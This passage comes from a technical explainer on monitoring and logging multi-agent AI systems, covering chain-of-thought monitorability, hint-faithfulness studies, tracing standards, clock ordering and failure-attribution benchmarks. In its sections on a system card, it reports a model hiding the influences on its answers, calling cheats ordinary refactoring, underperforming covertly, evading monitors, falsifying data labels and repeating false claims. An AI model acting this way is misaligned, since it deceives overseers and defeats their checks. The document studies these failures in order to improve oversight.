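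Access can also change during a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two outside groups' tests of the company's most capable released model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. Apollo Research tested the model for three days but could read its reasoning on only two. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

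A log should record which form of reasoning it holds for each step. Otherwise an empty field could mean that the model wrote no reasoning, that the provider withheld it, or that a summary failed to arrive.

### Beliefs, and suspicion of a test

In another AISI test, Astra worked on hard security challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. It often asked the user for permission to act, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. In some runs, Astra identified the replies as automated in its raw reasoning, which is evidence that it had not mistaken them for approval. Someone who saw only the messages and actions might think it had.

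Reasoning can also reveal that an agent suspects a test, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence. In a test of unintended behaviour between agents, OpenAI let its models find a message board with unauthorised instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol used the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra used the board in 27% and never followed the instructions. Actions alone can't show whether Astra respected the limits of its task or suspected a trap. OpenAI therefore has another model search the reasoning from well-behaved runs for signs that thoughts about oversight led to the good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this search interprets the text and doesn't establish a cause.

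Apollo found remarks about being tested in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, it did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Astra may have suspected a test in other runs too, since Apollo could count only written remarks.

### Measuring monitorability

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a second model, the monitor, could detect cheating by reading the reasoning of a model that wrote code. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor as highly reliable at detecting reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a good score without doing the task.

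In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader set of tests. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. In each test a model performs a task, the monitor answers a question about it, and the researchers compare the answer with a label from another source.

| Test | Question for the monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|
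| Intervention | Did a change to the input influence the answer? | A question with a hint added |
| Process | Which steps did the model take? | A maths problem that only certain theorems can solve |
| Outcome property | Does the output have a certain property? | Code that may pass its tests by cheating |

The monitor reads only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. A common score is

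g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property in question that the monitor correctly flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues prefer the product of the two rates to the better-known F1 score, which ignores true negatives. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that is right on 90% of both kinds of case scores 0.81.

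Interventions need another calculation, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer without the hint. Let p₁ be how often it gives that answer with the hint, and p₀ how often without. If p₁ is larger, the hint must account for at least this share of the hinted answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in a share *m* of those answers, the score is *m*/R, capped at 1. For example, if a hint raises the rate from 20% to 80%, R is 0.75. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30% of the hinted answers, the score is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4.

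In these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model that drafts many tokens at once was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though its reasoning was shorter. The study had no results for outcome properties because measuring how well a monitor catches bad behaviour requires examples of it, and the model never misbehaved on the one public dataset.

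### The hint experiments

A trace can help a monitor and still be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't accurately report what led to the answer. Anthropic researchers tested faithfulness in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

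Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers also tend to be shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. In a multi-agent system, the next agent often receives only the final answer, so a message log would omit most of these acknowledgements.

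All these percentages depend on who or what judges the text. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, its result was close to Anthropic's, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as far more faithful.

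The post also found that all thirty models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Excluding questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help reduced the gap to 19 points. Reasoning may therefore reveal more about a bad influence in a failed run than about a useful one in a successful run. Relying on this is risky, though, because the newest GPT-5.6 models often followed incorrect hints and rarely mentioned them, at least in the summaries of their reasoning.

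*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to judging a trace's faithfulness by whether it mentions a hint. It argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning.

### When the task requires written reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines the more practical question of whether the reasoning contains enough information to monitor models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems they couldn't solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. The problems weren't multiple-choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer plainly, while others were puzzles the model had to work out in writing.

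In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate detector, which had no information about whether a run included a clue, correctly classified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected about 99% when the clue was simple enough for the model to understand without reasoning. But METR had to prompt the models to use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

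Bürger and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can omit influences on its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. They gave models a difficult medical diagnosis task and kept the cases in which a model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

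Their explanation is that a model can need written reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. For instance, it might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing but then take the patient's age into account in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible when the model must devote many consecutive steps to it. METR's harder clues were puzzles that required many such steps, which may be why the two results differ so much.

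The method of Bürger and colleagues compares many answers with and without an attribute, so it can't establish whether the attribute influenced any particular answer. Similarly, even if replays showed that the word "urgent" in the planner's message made refunds more likely, an investigator couldn't conclude that the word caused the refund in a particular failed run.

### GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

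OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives this comparison for tests in which nobody asked the model to avoid detection:

| What the monitor read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
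| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. But in some tests the problem remained even when the reasoning was long. For example, including another person's opinion in a health question could change Astra's answer, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheat as an ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as a way around the rules.

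The better result for actions is only partly encouraging. In some tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged an influence more often, but in another it scored higher because it was worse at hiding a forbidden action.

Astra can also do more without written reasoning. AISI estimated that it can solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes this way, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but noted that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra is also better at controlling its reasoning. When OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while they reasoned, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in only 16.1% of traces that long, and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between such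 control and monitorability depended on the rule and the test, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is harder to monitor.

Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. Monitors that read both its reasoning and its actions were much better at detecting sabotage than monitors that read only its reasoning. They were far less useful against deliberate underperformance, because a deliberately wrong answer can look the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. It found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

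Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's reported looped design, which runs text through the same network layers several times and so allows more computation between written tokens. Several safety researchers feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and says it is still investigating the cause.

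On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to add that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also promises not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but doesn't specify the limit.

### Questions put to an agent during a run

An evaluator can also ask an agent directly, for example whether it has refunded an order. The model produces its answer as new text from its current input. After step 3, the payments agent might answer that it had tried and received no confirmation. Just before step 5, with the first call missing from its input, it would probably answer no. The ledger would contradict the second answer, but that answer would still be useful evidence of what information the agent had in its input.

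An agent can also give a false answer even when it has the relevant information. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its answers to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

Questioning an agent during a run can also change what it does. If someone asks the payments agent about earlier refunds just before step 5, it may check the ledger and never make the second payment, which would prevent the failure the evaluator is studying. The agent's answer can also influence later steps if it stays in the input. One hint in Young's experiment presented an answer as the model's own earlier answer, and models acknowledged its influence in only 35.5% of cases. Mentioning monitoring can have an effect too. In one OpenAI test, Astra wrote much less reasoning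 after being told that a monitor would read it.

A safer procedure is to question a copy:

1. Pause all the agents and save their inputs, memories and the environment state.
2. Start a copy of one agent from its saved input, with its tools and outgoing messages switched off.
3. Ask the question, and store it with the answer and the identifier of the step.
4. Discard the copy and let the original agents continue.

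Asking several copies is worthwhile because a single answer may be due to chance. In the LessWrong post's data, when models repeatedly retried questions they had first got wrong, they answered about 41% of them correctly at least once, without hints or any other new information.

### Readings of internal activations

Activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, might reveal something that an agent never writes down. Anyone with the model's weights and an exact copy of the input can recompute them after the run, which is another reason to save complete inputs.

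The usual tool is a linear probe, which turns a list of activations **x** into one score:

s = **w** · **x** + b

The values of **w** and b come from training on labelled examples, such as activations from agents that were or weren't secretly working together. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) applied this method to groups of agents, using four open-weight models. It recorded activations from five layers near the middle of the network, at the last token of each agent's public message. It then trained a probe to separate colluding agents from honest ones, with equal numbers of each.

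As a check, the researchers divided honest agents into two random groups and trained a second probe to tell them apart. It did little better than chance, so the method doesn't find differences where there are none. But if the colluders' instructions tell them to collude, a probe could still detect the instruction rather than the collusion, because the text the model processes includes each agent's instructions. Such a probe might miss agents that began to collude without being told to.

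OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading Astra's reasoning, but an outside evaluator would still depend on OpenAI for the results.

### Is reasoning reliable enough to use?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating chain-of-thought reasoning as a way to interpret a model. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning treated it this way, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. The findings on patients' sex support this warning, because a doctor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed a factor in the diagnosis. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* goes further and predicts that monitoring reasoning will very probably no longer serve its present purpose within a year.

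METR's results support a more limited use of reasoning traces, because a trace can be an incomplete explanation and still contain enough signs for a monitor to detect a complex behaviour. A plan to break a rule is a good reason to examine the tool calls that followed. If the trace contains no such plan, that is only weak evidence that the agent followed the rules, especially if the trace is short or summarised. A plausible justification in the trace may even lead an LLM judge to approve a bad action.

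Reid and colleagues recommend drawing on several kinds of evidence rather than trusting one. Many statements in a trace are easy to check in this way:

| Statement in the payments agent's reasoning | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "The planner asked for this refund" | The message log |
| "The first call timed out" | The tool-call record |
| "Nobody has refunded this order" | The payment provider's ledger |
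| "I'm paying because the planner asked me to" | Replays with and without the planner's request |

The first three statements concern events that left records elsewhere. The fourth is a claim about a cause, and replays can test only whether it holds as a general tendency.

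## Linking records across agents: identity, order and cause

To check the payments agent's claim that the planner asked for a refund, an investigator has to match a line in the agent's transcript with an entry in the message log. The refund run contains two requests for $80 and two refunds of $80, so matching by text or amount doesn't work. The records need shared identifiers and a reliable order before anyone can use them to look for a cause.

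### Identifiers and spans

The tracing tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues labels records with identifiers at several levels:

| Identifier | What it establishes | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Which execution a record belongs to | The same on every record |
| Agent | Which agent acted | Planner, lookup agent or payments agent |
| Step | Which of that agent's turns it was | The payments agent's first or second turn |
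| Message | Which message an agent sent or received | Separates the planner's two requests |
| Tool call | Which result belongs to which call | Separates the two refunds |

The tool numbers each agent's steps separately. The numbers give the order of one agent's steps, but the planner's third step may come before or after the payments agent's second.

An agent's name is not always enough to identify it. Some scaffolds start a fresh copy of an agent for every request. If the refund system did this, two copies of the payments agent would have issued the two refunds, and the second copy would have had no memory of the first call. A reader could not find this explanation in a log that records only the name "payments agent", so each copy needs its own identifier.

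Engineers who follow requests through many connected programs organise their records into spans. A span is one timed operation, such as a model call, with a start, an end and usually a parent, which is the operation that started it. With invented times, the spans for the two refunds might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | The whole run | 0 s | 55 s |
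| B | A | The planner's first refund request | 8 s | 41 s |
| C | B | The payments agent's first turn | 9 s | 41 s |
| D | C | Refund tool call, timed out | 10 s | 40 s |
| E | A | The planner's second refund request | 42 s | 50 s |
| F | E | The payments agent's second turn | 43 s | 50 s |
| G | F | Refund tool call, succeeded | 45 s | 47 s |

The two tool calls descend from different requests by the planner. If the payments agent had retried on its own, both calls would have C as their parent. An investigator can tell these two cases apart from the parent links, without reading any text.

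Spans from different machines join into one trace only if the software passes an identifier along with each request:

1. The planner's scaffold creates an identifier for the trace and another for the span of its request.
2. It attaches both to the message, outside the text that the model reads, so that a model can't miscopy them.
3. The payments agent's scaffold reads them, opens a new span with the same trace identifier, and enters the planner's span as its parent.
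4. It attaches the trace identifier and its own span identifier to the request it sends to the refund tool.

The chain breaks if any program drops the identifiers. The payment provider may ignore them, and an agent that leaves a note in a shared file usually attaches none. AlSayyad and colleagues describe how the wrapper in AgentTrace either passes on the identifiers it received or creates new ones. A broken chain can therefore produce two well-formed traces that look like unrelated runs.

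A single parent span also can't show every source when an agent combines several messages. If a planner writes a report from the replies of three specialists, the span for that step has one parent but three sources. Tracing software can add links to the specialists' spans, but a developer has to set up those links.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for creating and collecting traces that isn't tied to any vendor. Its semantic conventions fix the names and meanings of fields, so that one company's analysis program can read another company's spans. For agents, the main document is OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It names operations such as calling a model ("chat"), calling an agent ("invoke_agent"), running a tool ("execute_tool") and searching a data source ("retrieval"). It also sets out which fields a record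 of a call to an agent should contain:

| Requirement | Fields |
|---|---|
| Always | Operation, model provider |
| When available or applicable | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; requested model; type of error |
| Recommended | Model that responded, most sampling settings, token counts, reason the model stopped |
| Only if the developer opts in | Input and output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |

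Tools that follow these conventions leave out message content by default. An investigator could learn from such a trace that the planner called the payments agent twice, which models the two agents used and how many tokens they processed, but not what the planner asked for. OpenTelemetry advises caution about recording content because messages are likely to contain personal information. Even when developers opt in to recording it, the software may let them filter or shorten messages, so a recorded message may be incomplete.

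The list has no field for permissions or for the agent that made the call, although an investigator can often find the caller through the parent span. Seyedghorban and colleagues added their own fields for each message's sender, recipient and channel.

Nearly all the fields specific to AI have the status "Development", so their names and definitions may still change. The stable fields are general ones for errors and server addresses. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. These changes include new conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a count of reasoning tokens, and an operation for a whole workflow.

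These changes can leave a trace that looks uniform with two names for the same field. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry asks that existing tools built for version 1.36 or earlier keep sending the old format unless a developer switches to the new one. If the planner's software uses the old name and the payments agent's software uses the new one, a search for either name finds only one agent's records.

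The conventions have also moved to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the project's website. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, reports that the move happened with version 1.42.0 of the core conventions and describes the new schema as unreleased and still changing. Anyone who archives traces in late 2026 should therefore store the version of the conventions with them.

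### Clocks that differ

Sorting records by time can put them in the wrong order, because each machine stamps its records with its own clock. Suppose the planner asks the lookup agent about an order, and the lookup agent's software returns a saved answer after 100 milliseconds. Each message takes 50 milliseconds to travel. If the planner's clock is right and the lookup agent's clock is 300 milliseconds slow, the lookup agent stamps its reply 150 milliseconds earlier than the planner stamped the request.

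| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The planner sends the question | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| The lookup agent receives it | 50 ms | −250 ms |
| The lookup agent sends the reply | 150 ms | −150 ms |
| The planner receives the reply | 200 ms | 200 ms |

In the sorted log, the lookup agent's reply appears 150 milliseconds before the planner's question. This clock error reverses the logged order of any question and reply less than 300 milliseconds apart. Most model calls take longer than that, so exchanges between two agents often stay in order, but database writes, cached answers and quick tool calls often end up out of order. AgentTrace stamps its records in UTC, which prevents confusion about time zones but doesn't correct a slow clock.

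An investigator can estimate the error from the four recorded times. If t₁ to t₄ are the times in the log from top to bottom, the lookup agent's clock differs from the planner's by about

θ = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

The estimate here is (−250 − 350) / 2 = −300 milliseconds. It is exact because the messages took equally long in both directions. In general, the error can be as large as half the total travel time, and that half is 50 milliseconds here. Clocks also drift, so a long run needs repeated estimates.

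### Happened-before and vector clocks

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without comparing clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases:

- the same agent did both, and did *a* first
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt
- a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*

Two events are concurrent when Lamport's happened-before relation does not order them, even if one took place a minute earlier by the wall clock.

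Vector clocks let software compute this relation. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the system. It adds 1 to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it takes the larger of the two values for each agent and then adds 1 to its own counter. In the refund run, with counters in the order planner, lookup agent, payments agent, this gives:

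| Event | Counters |
|---|---|
| The planner asks about the order | (1, 0, 0) |
| The lookup agent receives the question | (1, 1, 0) |
| The lookup agent replies | (1, 2, 0) |
| The planner receives the reply | (2, 2, 0) |
| The planner requests a refund | (3, 2, 0) |
| The payments agent receives the request | (3, 2, 1) |
| The payments agent calls the refund tool | (3, 2, 2) |
| The planner requests a refund again | (4, 2, 0) |
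| The payments agent receives the second request | (4, 2, 3) |
| The payments agent calls the refund tool again | (4, 2, 4) |

One event happened before another if none of its counters is larger and at least one is smaller. So the lookup agent's reply, (1, 2, 0), happened before the first refund call, (3, 2, 2). But the first refund call and the planner's second request, (4, 2, 0), are concurrent, because the planner's counter is larger in the request and the payments agent's counter is larger in the refund call. When the planner made its second request, no chain of recorded messages led from the first refund call to the planner.

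The method adds one number per agent to every message, which becomes a burden in a system with thousands of agents. It also requires every participant to keep the counters, and an outside payment provider won't do that. An investigator can therefore tie the provider's ledger to the agents' records only through the provider's timestamps and shared references, such as an idempotency key.

### Why "before" does not mean "because of"

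The payments agent made both refund calls, so we know which came first, but its input at the second call contained nothing about the first. One step of an agent can therefore follow another without using any information from it. AlSayyad and colleagues write that nested spans and shared identifiers enforce "temporal causality" in AgentTrace. Those features can show which operation started another and in what order they ran, but not which information changed a decision.

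The happened-before relation can miss causes. If a planner repeats a request because no confirmation arrived, vector clocks don't capture that cause, since they count only the messages that do arrive. The relation also misses influence through an unlogged channel, such as a shared calendar, so two events could look concurrent even though one agent was following the other's instructions.

The relation is most useful for ruling out influence between events. If the log covers every channel and two events are concurrent, neither can have passed information to the other. If one happened before the other, influence was possible, and the investigator needs to find out what information the later event used.

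### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records this by linking each output to the inputs used to produce it. Many such graphs follow PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard with three kinds of node: entities (pieces of data), activities (operations that use or produce data) and agents. PROV uses "agent" for anyone or anything responsible for an activity, including people and companies. PROV-AGENT, by Souza and colleagues, extends the standard to prompts, model calls, responses and tool calls. Wang and colleagues classify it as a method that builds its graph by fixed rules while the system is running.

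For the second refund, such a graph could contain this path:

planner's second request → payments agent's model call → refund tool call → second $80 entry in the ledger

An investigator who traces back from the ledger entry reaches the planner's second request and the rest of the input at that step, but not the first refund call or its timeout, because neither was in the input. A list sorted by time would put the first call directly before the second and make a connection look likely.

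An investigator can also follow the graph forwards. If the lookup agent had read the wrong price, the investigator could follow the arrows from that price to every message and payment based on it.

A provenance graph is only as complete as the records behind it, as Wang and colleagues point out about PROV-AGENT and similar methods, which build a graph from recorded or reported links. Other methods use a language model to infer missing links from the trace. An inferred link may be right, but it is an interpretation, so the graph should mark it differently from a recorded one. Details such as a tool's arguments often remain in summaries or the original trace, so investigators need to be able to find those sources from the graph.

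Even a recorded link shows only that an item was in the input. A model call with 40 items in its input produces 40 links, even if the model ignored 39 of them. Wang and colleagues point out that testing whether one of the items affected the outcome still takes repeated replays.

### Run metadata

A comparison between two runs also depends on facts that apply to every step and so are easy to leave out of the records of individual steps. If a team rewords the planner's instructions and sees fewer double refunds, it can credit the new wording only if it knows that nothing else changed. These are the facts to store, with the place that OpenTelemetry's agent conventions give them:

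| Metadata | What can go wrong without it | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A provider updates the model under the same name | Requested and responding model |
| Prompts | A reworded instruction looks like a change in skill | Opt-in |
| Tool list | An agent appears to avoid a tool that it didn't have | Opt-in |
| Sampling settings | More randomness looks like less reliability | Recommended, except the seed, which applies only if the request includes one |
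| Permissions | A blocked action looks like good judgement | None |
| Code version | A fix to the scaffold looks like a better model | Only the agent's version, if the developer supplies it |

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested model and the model that responded, because they can differ. In its example, a program requests "gpt-4" and receives an answer from "gpt-4-0613". The recorded provider can also be wrong, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and logging software may label their models as OpenAI's.

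A seed is a number that sets the starting point for a model's random choices. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed as "more likely" to return the same result. Reusing a stored seed therefore makes a replay more likely to match the original, but it doesn't replace repeated runs.

The conventions advise against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large, but a team can store each version once and put only its hash in every trace. In a multi-agent system, the metadata has to cover each agent separately, since the planner and the payments agent may use different models or have different permissions. A change during the run also needs its own record, including the step at which it took effect. Without such metadata, investigators find the cause of a failure less often and compare runs less reliably.

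### Tokens, latency and calls per step

Token counts, response times (latency) and the number of calls per step take almost no effort to collect and contain no private text. They help identify which parts of a run to inspect. In the refund run, two calls to the refund tool would stand out if a normal run has one. A drop in input tokens can also be a sign of lost context. If the payments agent's input fell from 2,400 tokens at its first turn to 1,900 at its second, that would be a reason to compare the two inputs, though the counts alone don't show what was missing.

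Token counts from different tools may not be comparable. Providers often cache the repeated opening of an input and report those tokens separately. OpenTelemetry's guidance is to include them in the total. For an input with 900 cached tokens and 100 new ones, a tool that follows this guidance records 1,000, while another may record 100. A company that switched tools could therefore see a tenfold rise in recorded tokens without any change in its agents.

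Latency also needs careful interpretation. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed either one model call or one message between agents by one second and measured how much longer the whole run took. They ran each of 30 programming tasks five times per condition. They divided the extra time by the delay, so a result of 1 means the run took one second longer.

| System | Delayed model call | Delayed message |
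|---|---|---|
| Small demonstration with two agents | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| ChatDev, a larger team of programming agents | 48.1 | 59.2 |

These are means. The medians for ChatDev were 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very slow runs account for much of the effect. Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the large values to a small delay that spreads through many later steps. But a one-second pause doesn't normally change the text an agent reads, and ChatDev's runs vary by chance even without a delay, so some of the extra time may be ordinary variation. The timings alone can't show how much of the slowdown the delay caused.

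A low count of calls or tokens doesn't show that an agent did good work. A payments agent that skips the ledger check makes fewer calls, uses fewer tokens and finishes sooner than one that checks the ledger for an earlier refund. A high count can come from a loop or from real progress. To tell these apart, a method by George and colleagues, reviewed by Wang and colleagues, searches for repeated patterns of calls and then checks whether their content also repeats.

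### What a survey of 90 studies found

The survey by Wang and colleagues, dated November 2026, shows how much of this information existing methods keep. It covers studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Of the 90, 16 deal mainly with creating logs, 27 with organising them and 47 with analysing them. The survey compares the logging methods on ten yes-or-no criteria:

| Question | Criteria |
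|---|---|
| Where does the method observe the system? | Whole runs; individual model and tool calls; communication between agents or components |
| What does it keep? | Agents' identities and changing states; inputs and results; runtime metadata such as times and token counts; reasoning; permissions |
| How does it capture this? | Software built into the agent system; interception at an outside boundary |

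Methods keep links between agents less consistently than they keep an agent's own calls, partly because a record at each end of an exchange isn't enough to establish the link. The planner's log may show that it sent a request and the payments agent's log that it received one, but without a shared identifier nobody can be sure that the two entries refer to the same request. Some methods keep such links. For example, Mishra and colleagues' gateway, which ties actions to delegated permissions, also stores an identifier for each delegation.

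Wang and colleagues explain the similar gaps in records of reasoning and permissions by noting that software can observe inputs, outputs and times directly, while someone has to deliberately expose an agent's reasoning or attach a permission to an action. Later analysis can't restore information that wasn't logged. Watson, a program by Rombaut and colleagues, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but the result is a guess.

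The survey probably describes research tools better than commercial ones, because it excluded industrial documentation that lacked technical detail. A yes-or-no criterion also hides differences in quality, since a method that keeps one permission field and one that keeps the full chain of authority can both count as a yes.

The survey also finds that a shared format doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. Researchers can convert records from many systems into one list of standard actions and results, but the conversion depends on rules written for each system. For example, two refund tools might both log the status "success", one when the provider accepts the request and the other when the money reaches the customer. After conversion, the two fields look identical, and an evaluator who adds them up is counting accepted requests together with completed refunds.

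Wang and colleagues propose "semantic contracts", versioned definitions of terms such as message, delegation and state change that every framework would follow. Until those exist, it helps to keep the original records next to the converted ones, so that analysts have a chance to correct a bad conversion later. FOAP, a design by Billiris and Gill, keeps both and uses a language model to convert records as they arrive. In tests of its prototype, conversion succeeded less often as the records became more varied.

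## How much each record helps to find the cause of a failure

With linked records, an investigator can trace the second refund back to the planner's second request, but still has to decide which agent and which step were at fault. Researchers measure how much records help with this task, called failure attribution, by giving an investigator more or fewer records of the same failed runs and counting how often the investigator names the right step.

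### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the right step through an imagined repair. Take a run τ, and write Z(τ) = 1 if it failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Replace agent *i*'s mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keep every earlier step, and let the later steps adjust. Call the repaired run τ^(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

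Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts.

Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t ends in failure }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

These definitions can give different answers when a later agent is supposed to catch errors. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step *t*, and a verifier misses it at step *t* + 2. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the agent that invented the fact is responsible, because correcting the fact would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier missed the error. They make this exception only when the later agent was explicitly responsible for checking.

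The refund run has the same ambiguity. If the planner should have asked what happened to the first refund before requesting another, the earliest decisive mistake is the planner's, at step 4. If the payments agent's job includes checking for duplicates, failure became inevitable only when it paid again at step 5. Neither answer identifies what left the first call out of the payments agent's input, because under both definitions, only something that acts at a step can be blamed. A company that relied on the label could rewrite an agent's instructions without fixing the missing context.

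Nobody can try every possible continuation of a run. In practice, experts read the logs and judge which step was decisive.

### Who&When

In May 2025 Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program called CaptainAgent built 126 of these systems, each for a particular question. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks that require web research and tool use. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15–30% of the labels.

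GPT-4o then tried to find the responsible agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent (53.5% accuracy), and reading step by step was best for finding the step (14.2%).

Each figure is an average over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question. Some of the results behind these averages are very weak. Runs of the generated systems have at most ten steps, so a random guess finds the right step 19.1% of the time. Reading step by step without the correct answer found it only 15.3% of the time. On Magentic-One runs of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

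The three methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often responsible for failures. A team deciding which agent to improve first could use that result even if many of the verdicts on individual runs are wrong.

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote and, for the generated systems, their standing instructions and tools. They leave out the input context at each step. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 cases and judged that developers can't reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone in at least 21% of them, about 39 runs. In one case they re-ran the original system to restore the missing inputs, which made the decisive step much clearer.

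### Removing inputs and metadata

To measure the effect of the missing records, Chen and colleagues used their own collection of 220 failed runs, a benchmark called TraceElephant that they published in April 2026. These are the failures among 380 runs of three systems:

| System | How it works | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaptainAgent | Assembles a new team of agents for each question | 85 |
| Magentic-One | Has a fixed team under a central coordinator | 91 |
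| SWE-Agent | Uses a single agent to repair software | 44 |

SWE-Agent is not a multi-agent system, so the researchers treat its planning and tool-use parts as separate components. A fifth of the benchmark therefore tests something slightly different from the rest.

The benchmark includes the input, output and any tool logs of each step. It also includes metadata for the whole run: the task, the list of agents with their instructions and tools, and the system's design documents and code.

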